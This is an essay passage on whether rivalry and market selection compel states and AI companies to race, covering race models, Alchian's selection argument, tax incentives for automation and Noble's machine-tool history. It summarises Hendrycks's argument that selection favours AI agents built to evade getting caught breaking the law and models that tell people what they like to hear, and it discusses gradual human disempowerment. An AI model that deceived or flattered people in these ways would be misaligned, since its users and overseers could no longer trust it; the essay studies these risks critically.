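More information can make the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, while a team that knows nothing has to plan for an average case. When both capabilities are public and e = 1, the danger comes from close races. A leader who is 0.5 ahead sets safety at 0.5, but one who is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on e and μ. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both.

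This result may not count against arms control, which usually depends on inspection, because the teams in this model choose once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms respond to each other over time, a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Information therefore probably helps when rivals can use it to check a promise, and hurts when there is no promise and they learn only how close the race is.

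The number of teams matters too. With e = 1, μ = 2 and no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0 to 60%. A state can do little about how many rivals it has, so a structural account predicts this sort of effect. Halving enmity, e, in the two-team example cuts the risk by more than 40% wherever there was any. The model takes e as given, but if it depends partly on what leaders think of each other, the people in charge matter a good deal.

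In a newer model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the possible catastrophe is. By contrast, Roussel and colleagues, and Fudenberg and Koh, found that a high enough risk leads self-interested actors to hold back. Which result holds depends partly on what a cautious state gains by waiting. If its rival will go ahead anyway, the disaster hits both of them, and the cautious state has given up first place for nothing. But a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back if waiting makes the rival more likely to wait too, or makes the first AI safer.

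### The state's need for private investment

The rulers Tilly describes had to please the merchants who lent to them. Modern governments depend on private investment for jobs and tax revenue, which puts pressure on them even without a foreign rival.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described this pressure in *The Market as Prison* (1982). When a government proposes a rule that would reduce profits, businesses may invest less. If they do, unemployment rises, voters blame the government and officials back down. Lindblom argued that nobody has to organise this punishment. A company that cancels a factory may only be trying to avoid a loss, without lobbying ministers or even wanting the policy to fail. Replacing the ministers would make no difference, because their successors would need the same investment.

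Applied to AI, the argument is that a government that restricts a profitable use will lose data centres and start-ups to other places. American states have acted as if this were true. According to a 2026 Harvard Law School event description, they offered technology companies tax breaks, subsidies and deregulation in the hope of becoming the next Silicon Valley.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the general claim with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They asked whether a government could shift income from shareholders to workers without reducing investment, and found that it could shift almost any amount if the right taxes were already in place. These taxes would apply to profits that owners take out to spend, but not to profits they reinvest.

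Suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can either spend it now or invest it at 10% and spend $110 next year. If the tax on spending is 20% in both years, the choice is between $80 now and $88 later. If the tax is 50%, the choice is between $50 and $55. The higher tax leaves the owner much poorer, but waiting still yields 10% more, so the reason to invest is just as strong.

Now suppose the tax is 20% this year and the owner expects a new government to raise it to 50% next year. Spending the money now yields $80, and investing it yields only $55. So the owner takes the money out, and investment falls before the government has changed anything. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that the state depends weakly on capital when policy is settled and strongly when investors expect it to change, so a reforming government may face the most resistance before its reform begins.

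Their result applies only partly to AI, because it concerns how a state divides income. A government that wants a larger share of AI profits has more freedom than Lindblom's argument implies. But a ban on using AI software to screen job applicants makes investment in such software less attractive, however the state designs its taxes. A long public debate about possible restrictions could deter more investment than a clear rule would.

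The state's need for investment can also conflict with its rivalry with other states. If the United States cared only about staying ahead of China, it would presumably keep its best chips at home, but chip makers want to sell them. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and they infer that the government has not consistently behaved like a state in a race. When the two pressures conflict, officials have some freedom to choose between them.

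### Enemies, rivals and friends

Alexander Wendt thought that Waltz had inferred too much from anarchy. His 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* argues that the absence of a world government does not by itself make states enemies, and that states learn to fear or trust each other from how they treat each other. Wendt later gave the example that the United States worries less about 500 British nuclear weapons than about five North Korean ones.

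In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguishes three "cultures of anarchy", in which states see each other as enemies, who may try to destroy each other; as rivals, who compete but accept each other's right to exist; or as friends, who settle disputes without war. This gives an account of where e in the race model comes from.

A realist can reply that a friendly state may become an enemy, so a careful government prepares for what others could do, whatever they currently intend. Wendt thinks hostility between states rests on shared expectations, which each side's precautions keep confirming, so a president cannot end it just by thinking kindly of the other side. A leader may therefore feel as compelled as Waltz would predict, even though the two states could have had a different relationship.

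Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, applied a similar argument to AI in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he finds that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He says the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

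Much of the evidence concerns what China is doing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not an independent check on that paper.

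The evidence that China is not racing leaves some room for doubt. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and a state with a secret programme would not put it in a published plan. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from investors and its share offering, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Chinese companies may spend less because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If so, China's restraint is a result of its position and could end if that position improved.

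In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions whether whoever reaches AGI first would gain a permanent advantage. A Lowy Institute commentary also casts doubt on this, arguing that Chinese developers would probably follow closely behind an American breakthrough. If they are right, states face something more like ordinary economic competition, in which they can tolerate coming second.

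### Who tells the story of the race

The historian Niall Ferguson sees the rivalry between states as more basic than the race between companies. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks this rivalry largely explains why the United States does not regulate the race between its companies, and that controlling the companies requires an agreement with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives some support to his explanation. It quotes senators from both parties on the need to beat China, and argues that the language of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice regulation at home.

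However, companies may also be using the rivalry with China to influence states. Transformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. According to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a safety-testing bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

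Tilly compared early states to protection rackets, because they often charged their subjects for defence against dangers that the rulers had exaggerated or created. AI companies similarly benefit from the story that Washington must race. The story could still be true, and some of the people who tell it sincerely believe it, but the companies' interest in it makes Washington's claim that it must race weaker evidence that rivalry forces it to. The lobbying is also hard to reconcile with a strong form of Lindblom's argument. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates, and they would have had little reason to spend money this way if governments had no choice about AI policy.

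American policy has also changed with the people in charge. Joe Biden's advisers believed that the first country to reach AGI might gain a lasting advantage, and tried to stop China from getting there by restricting its access to chips. Several of Donald Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close and wanted the world to run on American technology, which meant selling more of it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Rivalry may explain why both administrations wanted to beat China, but it does not explain which policy each chose.

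The claim that the United States and China are in an AI race could start one even if it is false, if Chinese leaders come to believe it and respond in kind. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one person's report, and it does not show that Chinese policy changed. If it did change for this reason, later leaders in both countries would face the kind of pressure Waltz described, even if they had never believed in the race.

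## The case that selection overrides intentions in the long run

Marx's capitalists and Waltz's governments respond to pressure because they see what their rivals are doing and fear falling behind. Another argument for structural compulsion relies on selection, the process by which organisations that grow faster come to dominate, whatever anyone in them intends. Selection can work even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose half the companies in a market turn down profitable uses of AI that trouble them, and the other half don't. If the second half grows faster, most AI will eventually come from companies that accept those uses, without anyone having changed their mind.

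### Profits without a profit motive

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that economists could predict how an industry would change without assuming that its firms were well informed or even trying to maximise profit. In one example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew it had petrol. If the petrol supply moves to another road, the traffic moves too, without any driver changing route.

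Profits correspond to the petrol in this story. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever they were trying to do. Alchian also imagines that wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer, perhaps truthfully, that they have not adjusted their workforce. But firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive, so the average surviving firm uses fewer workers per machine than before. By the same logic, someone could get honest answers from every AI executive about their goals and still be wrong about what the industry will do.

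Alchian thought that real firms copy competitors that seem to be doing well, rather than acting at random, and that they sometimes copy badly and hit on something better. In the paper, he compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

Parts of Alchian's paper make selection look less like compulsion. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, and Alchian compares this to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. If every AI company were equally cautious, none would lose its place in the market by being cautious.

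Success that looks like fitness can also be luck. Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and studying the leaders' technique would be pointless. Similarly, a company's size is poor evidence that the market rewarded its lack of scruples unless we know how many unscrupulous companies failed.

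According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists treat Alchian's paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. The mainstream reading goes beyond what Alchian wrote, because firms in his paper need only positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. A firm that earns more than it needs to survive has some room to pursue other aims.

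### How fast restrained firms lose ground

Let s be the market share of restrained firms, r their yearly growth rate and g the growth rate of everyone else. After t years,

s/(1 − s) = [s₀/(1 − s₀)] × [(1 + r)/(1 + g)]ᵗ

where s₀ is the share they started with. If the two groups start equal, s₀/(1 − s₀) is 1. When the restrained firms have fallen to a tenth of the market, s/(1 − s) is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Solving for time gives t = ln 9 / ln[(1 + g)/(1 + r)].

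If restrained firms grow 8% a year and the others 10%, this comes to 2.197/0.0183, or about 120 years. If the rates are 20% and 50%, it comes to 2.197/0.223, or about 10 years.

| Growth of restrained firms | Growth of other firms | Years to fall from half the market to a tenth | Years to fall from nine tenths to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 10% | 480 | 960 |
| 8% | 10% | 120 | 240 |
| 5% | 10% | 47 | 94 |
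| 20% | 50% | 10 | 20 |

How soon intentions stop mattering depends mainly on how much faster unrestrained firms grow than restrained ones. A large head start makes much less difference, since restrained firms that begin with nine tenths of the market last only twice as long as those that begin with half.

A firm might grow at 8% a year because it earns 10% on its capital and spends a fifth of its profit on safety research or on keeping promises, while its rivals reinvest everything. Even at that level of spending, the rivals would need more than a century to reduce such firms to a tenth of the market. By then the managers, the technology and the law would all have changed several times, so selection would explain very little about what these firms did in any given decade. If the growth rates were 20% and 50%, the same decline could happen within one chief executive's tenure.

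Gaps that large are possible only in an industry where some firms are growing very fast, as in AI. In a mature industry where the leaders grow 3% a year, a firm could trail them by 30 percentage points only by shrinking. Selection may therefore be strongest while AI is young, and weaken later. Economists have measured how strong selection is in other industries.

Firms can also lose market share without going out of business. In the example, the firms that grow 20% a year are six times their original size when their share has fallen to a tenth of the market. They can still keep their promises, but they have lost most of their influence over how the world uses AI. The example is therefore better evidence that an industry is compelled than that each company is.

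### Which firms the market favours

Economists after Alchian asked whether selection favours the firms that pursue profit hardest. Blume and Easley (2007) review the mixed answers in *Market Competition and Selection*. Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson studied a market where prices are fixed, every firm has the same technology and growth comes from reinvested profits. In that market, profit maximisers grow fastest and take over. But Blume and Easley found that when prices respond to what firms do, the most profitable way to run a firm depends on which other firms are in the market. The process may then never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

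In a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends never keeps more than a certain amount of money in reserve, because its owners would rather have the rest. Sooner or later a run of losses uses up the reserve and the firm goes bankrupt. A firm that holds back more money than its owners would like is more likely to survive.

Selection among investors can also fail, by favoring those who are too optimistic. In an economy where people cannot trade or insure against every risk, over-optimistic investors may push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors spend more and save less, which shrinks their share of total wealth. If something similar happened in AI, the companies with the most over-optimistic backers could outgrow the others for a long time without being more profitable.

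### Futures that nobody chose

Nick Bostrom, who later worked on the race model above, applied the same reasoning to much longer periods. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he asked what would happen if digital minds competed freely for resources. In one of his scenarios, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious but give up art, humour and play, because minds that work all the time acquire more resources. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that could stop this competition, though it might also enforce bad rules. The share equation suggests that the people who want a singleton would have to set it up early, while they still have the influence to do so.

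The central principle of the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, is that competitors for one thing sooner or later get a chance to gain more of it by giving up some other value. Those who do so prosper while the rest die out. Eventually everyone has given up the value, so it is gone and nobody is ahead. Alexander gives the example of rats on an island that make art in their spare time until other rats use that time to find food and breed.

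Alexander thinks spare resources and physical limits hold the process back. As long as the island has more food than the rats can eat, the artists among them survive. He worries that technology will remove these protections.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume complete selfishness, and that making people only 95% selfish would change the outcome. This is a good reply to the prisoner's dilemma, where a little concern for others can change the payoffs, but a weaker one to the selection argument, which does not depend on the rats being selfish. To counter selection, kindness would have to help kind actors grow, for example by making them better partners, or lead them to agree on a limit that binds everyone.

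In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has taken in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The essay uses the rise of agriculture as a precedent. Early farmers seem to have been shorter and less healthy than the foragers around them, but an acre of crops fed more people, so farming communities came to outnumber foraging ones. Farming spread over thousands of years, when no government could have regulated it. The example shows that selection can override preferences under those conditions, but it leaves open what selection can do to an industry that a few states regulate.

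### Selection among AI systems

The same argument can apply to the AI systems themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified for natural selection: individuals must differ, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI agents meet all three because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new models out of old ones, and customers adopt some far more than others.

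Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The competitor's agent can do everything the first agent can, plus some profitable things that are illegal. Other companies see the results and copy the less scrupulous design. Hendrycks adds that many generations of AI could pass within one human lifetime, so selection that takes thousands of years in nature might happen very quickly in AI.

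The three conditions are enough to show that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. Hendrycks describes how Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer, which had a reputation for being slow and insecure. In that case, selection favoured something users wanted. For now, people also decide which AI systems to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed, and they could favour honest systems.

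Hendrycks answers that people can select only for what they can see. An AI that appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, and a model trained on human approval may learn to tell people what they like to hear. Hendrycks also points out that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, whereas the deep learning systems that replaced such programs are far more capable but far harder to understand. Researchers gave up inspectable rules, a safety property, because they cared more about performance. But they did so knowingly, so this is at least as good an example of people choosing performance as of a process escaping their control.

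### When companies and states no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice. It gives more weight to a less visible reason, that companies and states have always needed people. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most have it because somebody needs their work.

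States have likewise needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even an autocrat needs enough of them to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly to argue that rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers for a modern economy and willing recruits for a mass army.

If AI can do the work, these reasons weaken. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that hands them over to faster and cheaper systems. A state funded by taxes from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens. This can happen without any official becoming crueller. Welfare payments or shares in AI companies might keep people comfortable for a while, but they would have less and less say in how companies and states use their resources.

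Oil states give some idea of what this might look like. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay replying to the Mechanize piece discussed below, mentions the "resource curse", in which abundant natural resources encourage rulers to focus on controlling those resources instead of treating people well. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so institutions can apparently survive for decades after a government starts to depend less on ordinary taxpayers. Norway is only a partial test, however, because it still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and its army.

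*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument would not hold if AI stopped improving while companies still needed large numbers of people. Progress was rapid in 2026, but the argument requires AI to replace people in nearly every role that gives them bargaining power, including physical work and military service.

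Unlike Alchian, Kulveit and colleagues describe a change in what the market and the state reward. Companies may have kept many promises to the public only because the public were also their workers and customers. Leaders who sincerely want to benefit everyone could find this more expensive each year and lose ground to leaders who don't try.

### Whether the future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, take the argument furthest. They run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and compare it to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them, because a person with better tools can still clean only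 one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. They think a company can only choose whether to speed up this automation or leave it to others.

Much of Barnett and colleagues' evidence comes from simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of each other's work. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain built jet engines independently in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

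These cases show that individual inventors are often replaceable. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. The cases are weaker evidence that people cannot choose between kinds of AI. Hall and Héroult drew on the same published chemistry and wanted the same metal, so we can infer little from their shared result about what would have happened if their societies had wanted different things. An invention's existence also does not determine how people use it.

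Barnett and colleagues also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads, yet never used carts. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but Drago notes that people can push a wheelbarrow. Insisting that the wheel eventually arrived with the Spanish makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can then say of any missing technology that it hasn't arrived yet.

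Drago has a similar complaint about the essay's nuclear examples. Barnett and colleagues say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were good substitutes, while nuclear weapons spread because they had no close substitute. Drago thinks they are judging how useful a technology was by whether people adopted it. Researchers could avoid this by estimating a technology's advantage before it is adopted, say from the cost savings in a trial, and then checking whether technologies with a large estimated advantage always spread.

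Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is a counterexample so far. Their explanation is that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage. In the share equation, the growth gap is tiny and the number of years needed is large. This is a sensible answer, but it limits the thesis to technologies that bring a large advantage quickly. They therefore need to show that, in every trade, fully autonomous AI has such an advantage over AI that works with people. The room-cleaning example makes this plausible for some jobs.

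Drago's best example is renewable energy. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, but governments and investors who worried about climate change paid for them anyway, and they became cheap enough to compete. Selection now favours technologies it would once have eliminated, because people acted on their intentions early enough to change the costs. Drago hopes that AI designed to assist workers could follow the same path, though it would have to become competitive before most people lose their jobs, since they would be its paying customers.

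*Water Above the Ocean* is a more sympathetic reply, by someone who believes that technology largely shapes societies. It points out that a lot of water is nowhere near the valley floor, including lakes, clouds, and ice that has stayed frozen for over a million years. Similarly, monarchies survive in an age of democracy, and the Amish survive despite the incentives of the modern world. The essay concedes that in feudal times a stronger neighbour would have conquered a less efficient society, so the Amish may owe their survival to living inside a state that protects them. Their growth also depends on what one counts, since they own a negligible share of the economy but their population doubles about every twenty years.

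The essay also argues that the same outcome can come about in very different ways. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Barnett and colleagues say they can hasten full automation, so by their own account their choices affect how long everyone has to prepare for it. They would need to defend the choice to hasten it even if automation were inevitable. They do argue that automation would bring cures and abundance sooner, but they spend much less space on this than on arguing that automation is coming.

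### From selection to a fixed outcome

Selection decides an outcome only if the differences between competitors persist. If a company is careful under one chief executive and reckless under the next, its growth does not preserve either trait. Imitation can spread a winning practice through an industry in months without driving any company out, but managers choose to copy the practice, so the argument again depends on somebody feeling pressure. AI models pass on their traits more faithfully than companies do, because they can be copied exactly, but developers can also edit a model and may be able to remove a trait that selection has favoured.

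The growth gap must also last, as in the mechanism Dafoe proposed for states. In the slowest row of the table above, selection requires restrained firms to grow half a percentage point less than their competitors every year for nearly five centuries. One scandal that drives customers to the restrained firms could undo the effect of decades of slower growth.

Even a large and persistent gap may not last if somebody can change the rules. Suppose careless firms grow 10% a year and careful ones 8%, and a government then makes firms pay for the harm they cause. If this cuts the careless firms' growth to 6%, the careful firms will go from half the market to 90% in about 118 years. The lawmakers' intentions will have affected which firms win, even if the firms' own intentions haven't changed. Hendrycks accepts that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competition that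 selection depends on. Kulveit makes a related objection to the Mechanize essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He argues that humanity is not very coordinated at present but could become so, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop.

Governments that make the rules may also face competition. A government that slows its own companies has to consider foreign ones, and a bloc of careful countries could shrink relative to the rest, just as careful firms do. Selection among states is usually slow, though. The consolidation of European states that Tilly described took four centuries. Companies can influence the rules much sooner. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people to spend some of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which would make later restrictions harder to pass. If they are right, careful firms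 and their supporters have the best chance of getting a rule passed while those firms still hold a large share of the market.

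## The case that law and politics choose how technology is used

If a rule made careless firms pay for the harm they cause, they would compete as fiercely as before, but different conduct would be most profitable. Several historians and economists accept that competition puts firms under pressure, but argue that laws, taxes, ownership and organised groups normally determine which conduct it rewards, and that people can change all of these. On this view, a company may have little choice about how it uses AI even though the society around it has a good deal of choice.

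### Two ways to automate a lathe

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble studied a choice that American industry made after the Second World War. Manufacturers wanted lathes and other machine tools that ran automatically but could switch easily from one metal part to another. General Electric built one solution, record-playback, in 1946–47. A skilled machinist cut the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. In the other solution, numerical control, a programmer converted a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutting tool.

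Record-playback left the machinist in charge of the program. With numerical control, someone in an office could write it, so managers depended less on the people on the shop floor. Noble argued that this was one reason industry chose numerical control. Cost does not explain the choice well. The Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959, and Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts the military's spending on development alone at $62 million. The machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, and it was the Air Force that created a market for them.

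Noble's argument depends on record-playback having been a workable rival, and the evidence for that is thin. A recording can only repeat what a machinist has already done by hand. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves. Cutting these can require moving a tool along several axes at once, which few people could do accurately by hand, so the Air Force may have had a good technical reason for its choice. Record-playback could handle simpler parts, but nobody spent $62 million on improving it, so we don't know how much better it could have become.

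Critics also doubted that numerical control took power away from workers. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, wrote to The New York Review of Books in 1984 that small workshops had embraced it because it was practical for batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Kuttner had never seen it work without an experienced machinist in control, and claimed that small workshops had about 90% of the machines. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied that in a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the machines. But Fallows agreed that Noble had exaggerated the harm to workers.

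Both sides may have been right about different workplaces. The sociologist Earl Lundgren surveyed larger shops in the late 1960s and saw planning move from the shop floor to the office. If the same machine gave a machinist more control in a ten-person workshop and less in an aircraft factory, its effects depended on who owned it and how they organised the work. The workshops' enthusiasm in 1984 is also weak evidence about which design was better in 1949, because by then numerical control had been improved for decades, partly with public money.

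Noble's history is evidence against technological determinism, but someone who believes in structural compulsion can accept most of it, because almost any factory manager, whatever their character, would have liked to depend less on skilled workers. The Air Force's role is harder to explain by market competition, since it was worried about the Soviet Union and did not have to match a competitor's prices. Yet its money helped determine which machines private firms could later afford.

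### The direction of invention

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson made a broader version of this argument in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that new technology does not automatically raise wages. In the early decades of British industrialisation, output grew but most workers' pay hardly rose. Pay rose faster later in the nineteenth century, when workers had gained unions and votes, and when railways and other new industries created new kinds of jobs.

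Acemoglu and Johnson argue that people also choose which technologies to invent, and that the choice reflects who has power. Part of the reason is commercial, since developers work on what they expect customers to buy. Suppose a company could build software that replaces teachers or software that warns teachers which pupils are about to struggle. If schools can save more money by cutting staff, the first product will sell better, and the company will spend more on improving it. After ten years it may be the better product. Someone who compares the two then will conclude that the technology was naturally better suited to replacing teachers, when the difference came from what schools had paid for.

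In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu republished, Acemoglu gives four reasons the AI industry focuses on automation. Big technology companies have existing businesses in software and advertising to protect, and their dominance keeps out newcomers with other ideas. The other two reasons are an ideological attachment to AGI and a low opinion of human skills. If these beliefs matter as much as Acemoglu thinks, different leaders would build different products, and the companies are less compelled than they appear. A structuralist would answer that investors choose founders who hold such beliefs.

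Acemoglu also predicts in the essay that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. That may prove far too low, given how fast the models improved in 2026. But his argument about the direction of AI doesn't depend on this prediction, and which kind of AI companies build matters more as AI becomes able to do more work.

### How a tax rate changes what a firm automates

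Taxes are a clear example. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) calculated effective tax rates, which combine all the taxes and allowances that affect a cost. For a machine, the effective rate is the share of its return, after depreciation, that goes to taxes instead of investors. They put the rate on labour at 25.5%, or 33.5% counting the benefits that people lose by working. The rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

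About half of that fall came from depreciation allowances, which let a firm deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profits. The 2017 law let firms deduct the whole cost in the first year. This provision began to phase out after 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) therefore still gives the 2020 paper's 5% as the current rate.

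Suppose a firm can fill a role with a worker who wants $32,000 in take-home pay, or with a $200,000 software system that loses 15% of its value each year. The system's investors want a 6% return after tax. With a 25.5% tax on labour, the worker costs the firm 32,000/(1 − 0.255), or about $43,000 a year. With a 5% tax on software, the system costs 200,000 × [0.15 + 0.06/(1 − 0.05)], or about $42,600 a year, so the firm buys the software. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

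| Tax on labour | Tax on software | Yearly cost of worker | Yearly cost of software | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $32,000 | $42,000 | Worker |
| 25.5% | 20% (as in 2000) | $43,000 | $45,000 | Worker |
| 25.5% | 5% (now) | $43,000 | $42,600 | Software |
| 18.22% | 26.65% | $39,100 | $46,400 | Worker |

The firm has the same goal and technology in every row. Any chief executive who departed from the last column would lose money, whatever they thought of automation. The example ignores how wages and investors' demands would adjust to the taxes, so the real effect would be smaller.

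The last row shows the tax rates that Acemoglu and colleagues consider best for households, given the revenue the government needs. Labour gets the lower rate because other flaws in the labour market already keep employment too low. Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would raise employment by about 4% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. Both changes are modest. Under any plausible tax, firms will buy a machine that is far cheaper than a person, so taxes mainly affect the choice when the two cost about the same.

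A tax on automation itself could target those cases where automating barely saves money. If other taxes stay as they were in the 2010s, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a rate of 10.15%. A firm would then automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15%. It would not adopt the software in the example, which saves less than 1%, but it would adopt a system that saved 15%. Automation that saves less than 1% barely raises productivity but still displaces a worker, so society loses little by giving it up.

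These estimates come from a model, and evidence from actual tax changes is less favourable to the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a comparison of American counties by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, in which those that gained more from faster depreciation ended up with 2% more employment and no change in wages. Cheaper machines seem to have created jobs there overall. Acemoglu and colleagues do not deny that this can happen, but they think cutting capital taxes is an expensive way to create jobs. According to the MIT Stone Center, the cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 per job, whereas cutting taxes on labour would have cost less than $46,000.

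Two American think tanks also object to the proposal. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of self-checkout machines to argue that the model leaves out the useful work staff do once they no longer have to run a till. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2020), disputes the comparison of tax rates and expects higher taxes on machinery to slow wage growth. Even if the critics are right about which tax is best, they agree with Acemoglu that the tax code affects how much firms automate, since otherwise they would have no reason to worry about the tax.

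AI complicates the calculation because many firms rent it and own no machine. The economist Raghuram Rajan notes in *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) that an American firm pays social security contributions for each worker but not for AI. He suggests taxing firms' use of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, at a rate that starts low and rises with experience. Acemoglu's position has shifted slightly, from favouring a lower tax rate on labour than on capital in the 2020 model to calling for equal rates in the July 2026 essay.

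### Slow spread through institutions

Changing the law takes years, so this view is more convincing if AI also takes years to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet and will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish three stages, each with its own speed limits: inventing a method, such as the large language model, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. A hospital cannot use a new model until somebody has built a suitable product, regulators have allowed it and the staff have reorganised their work.

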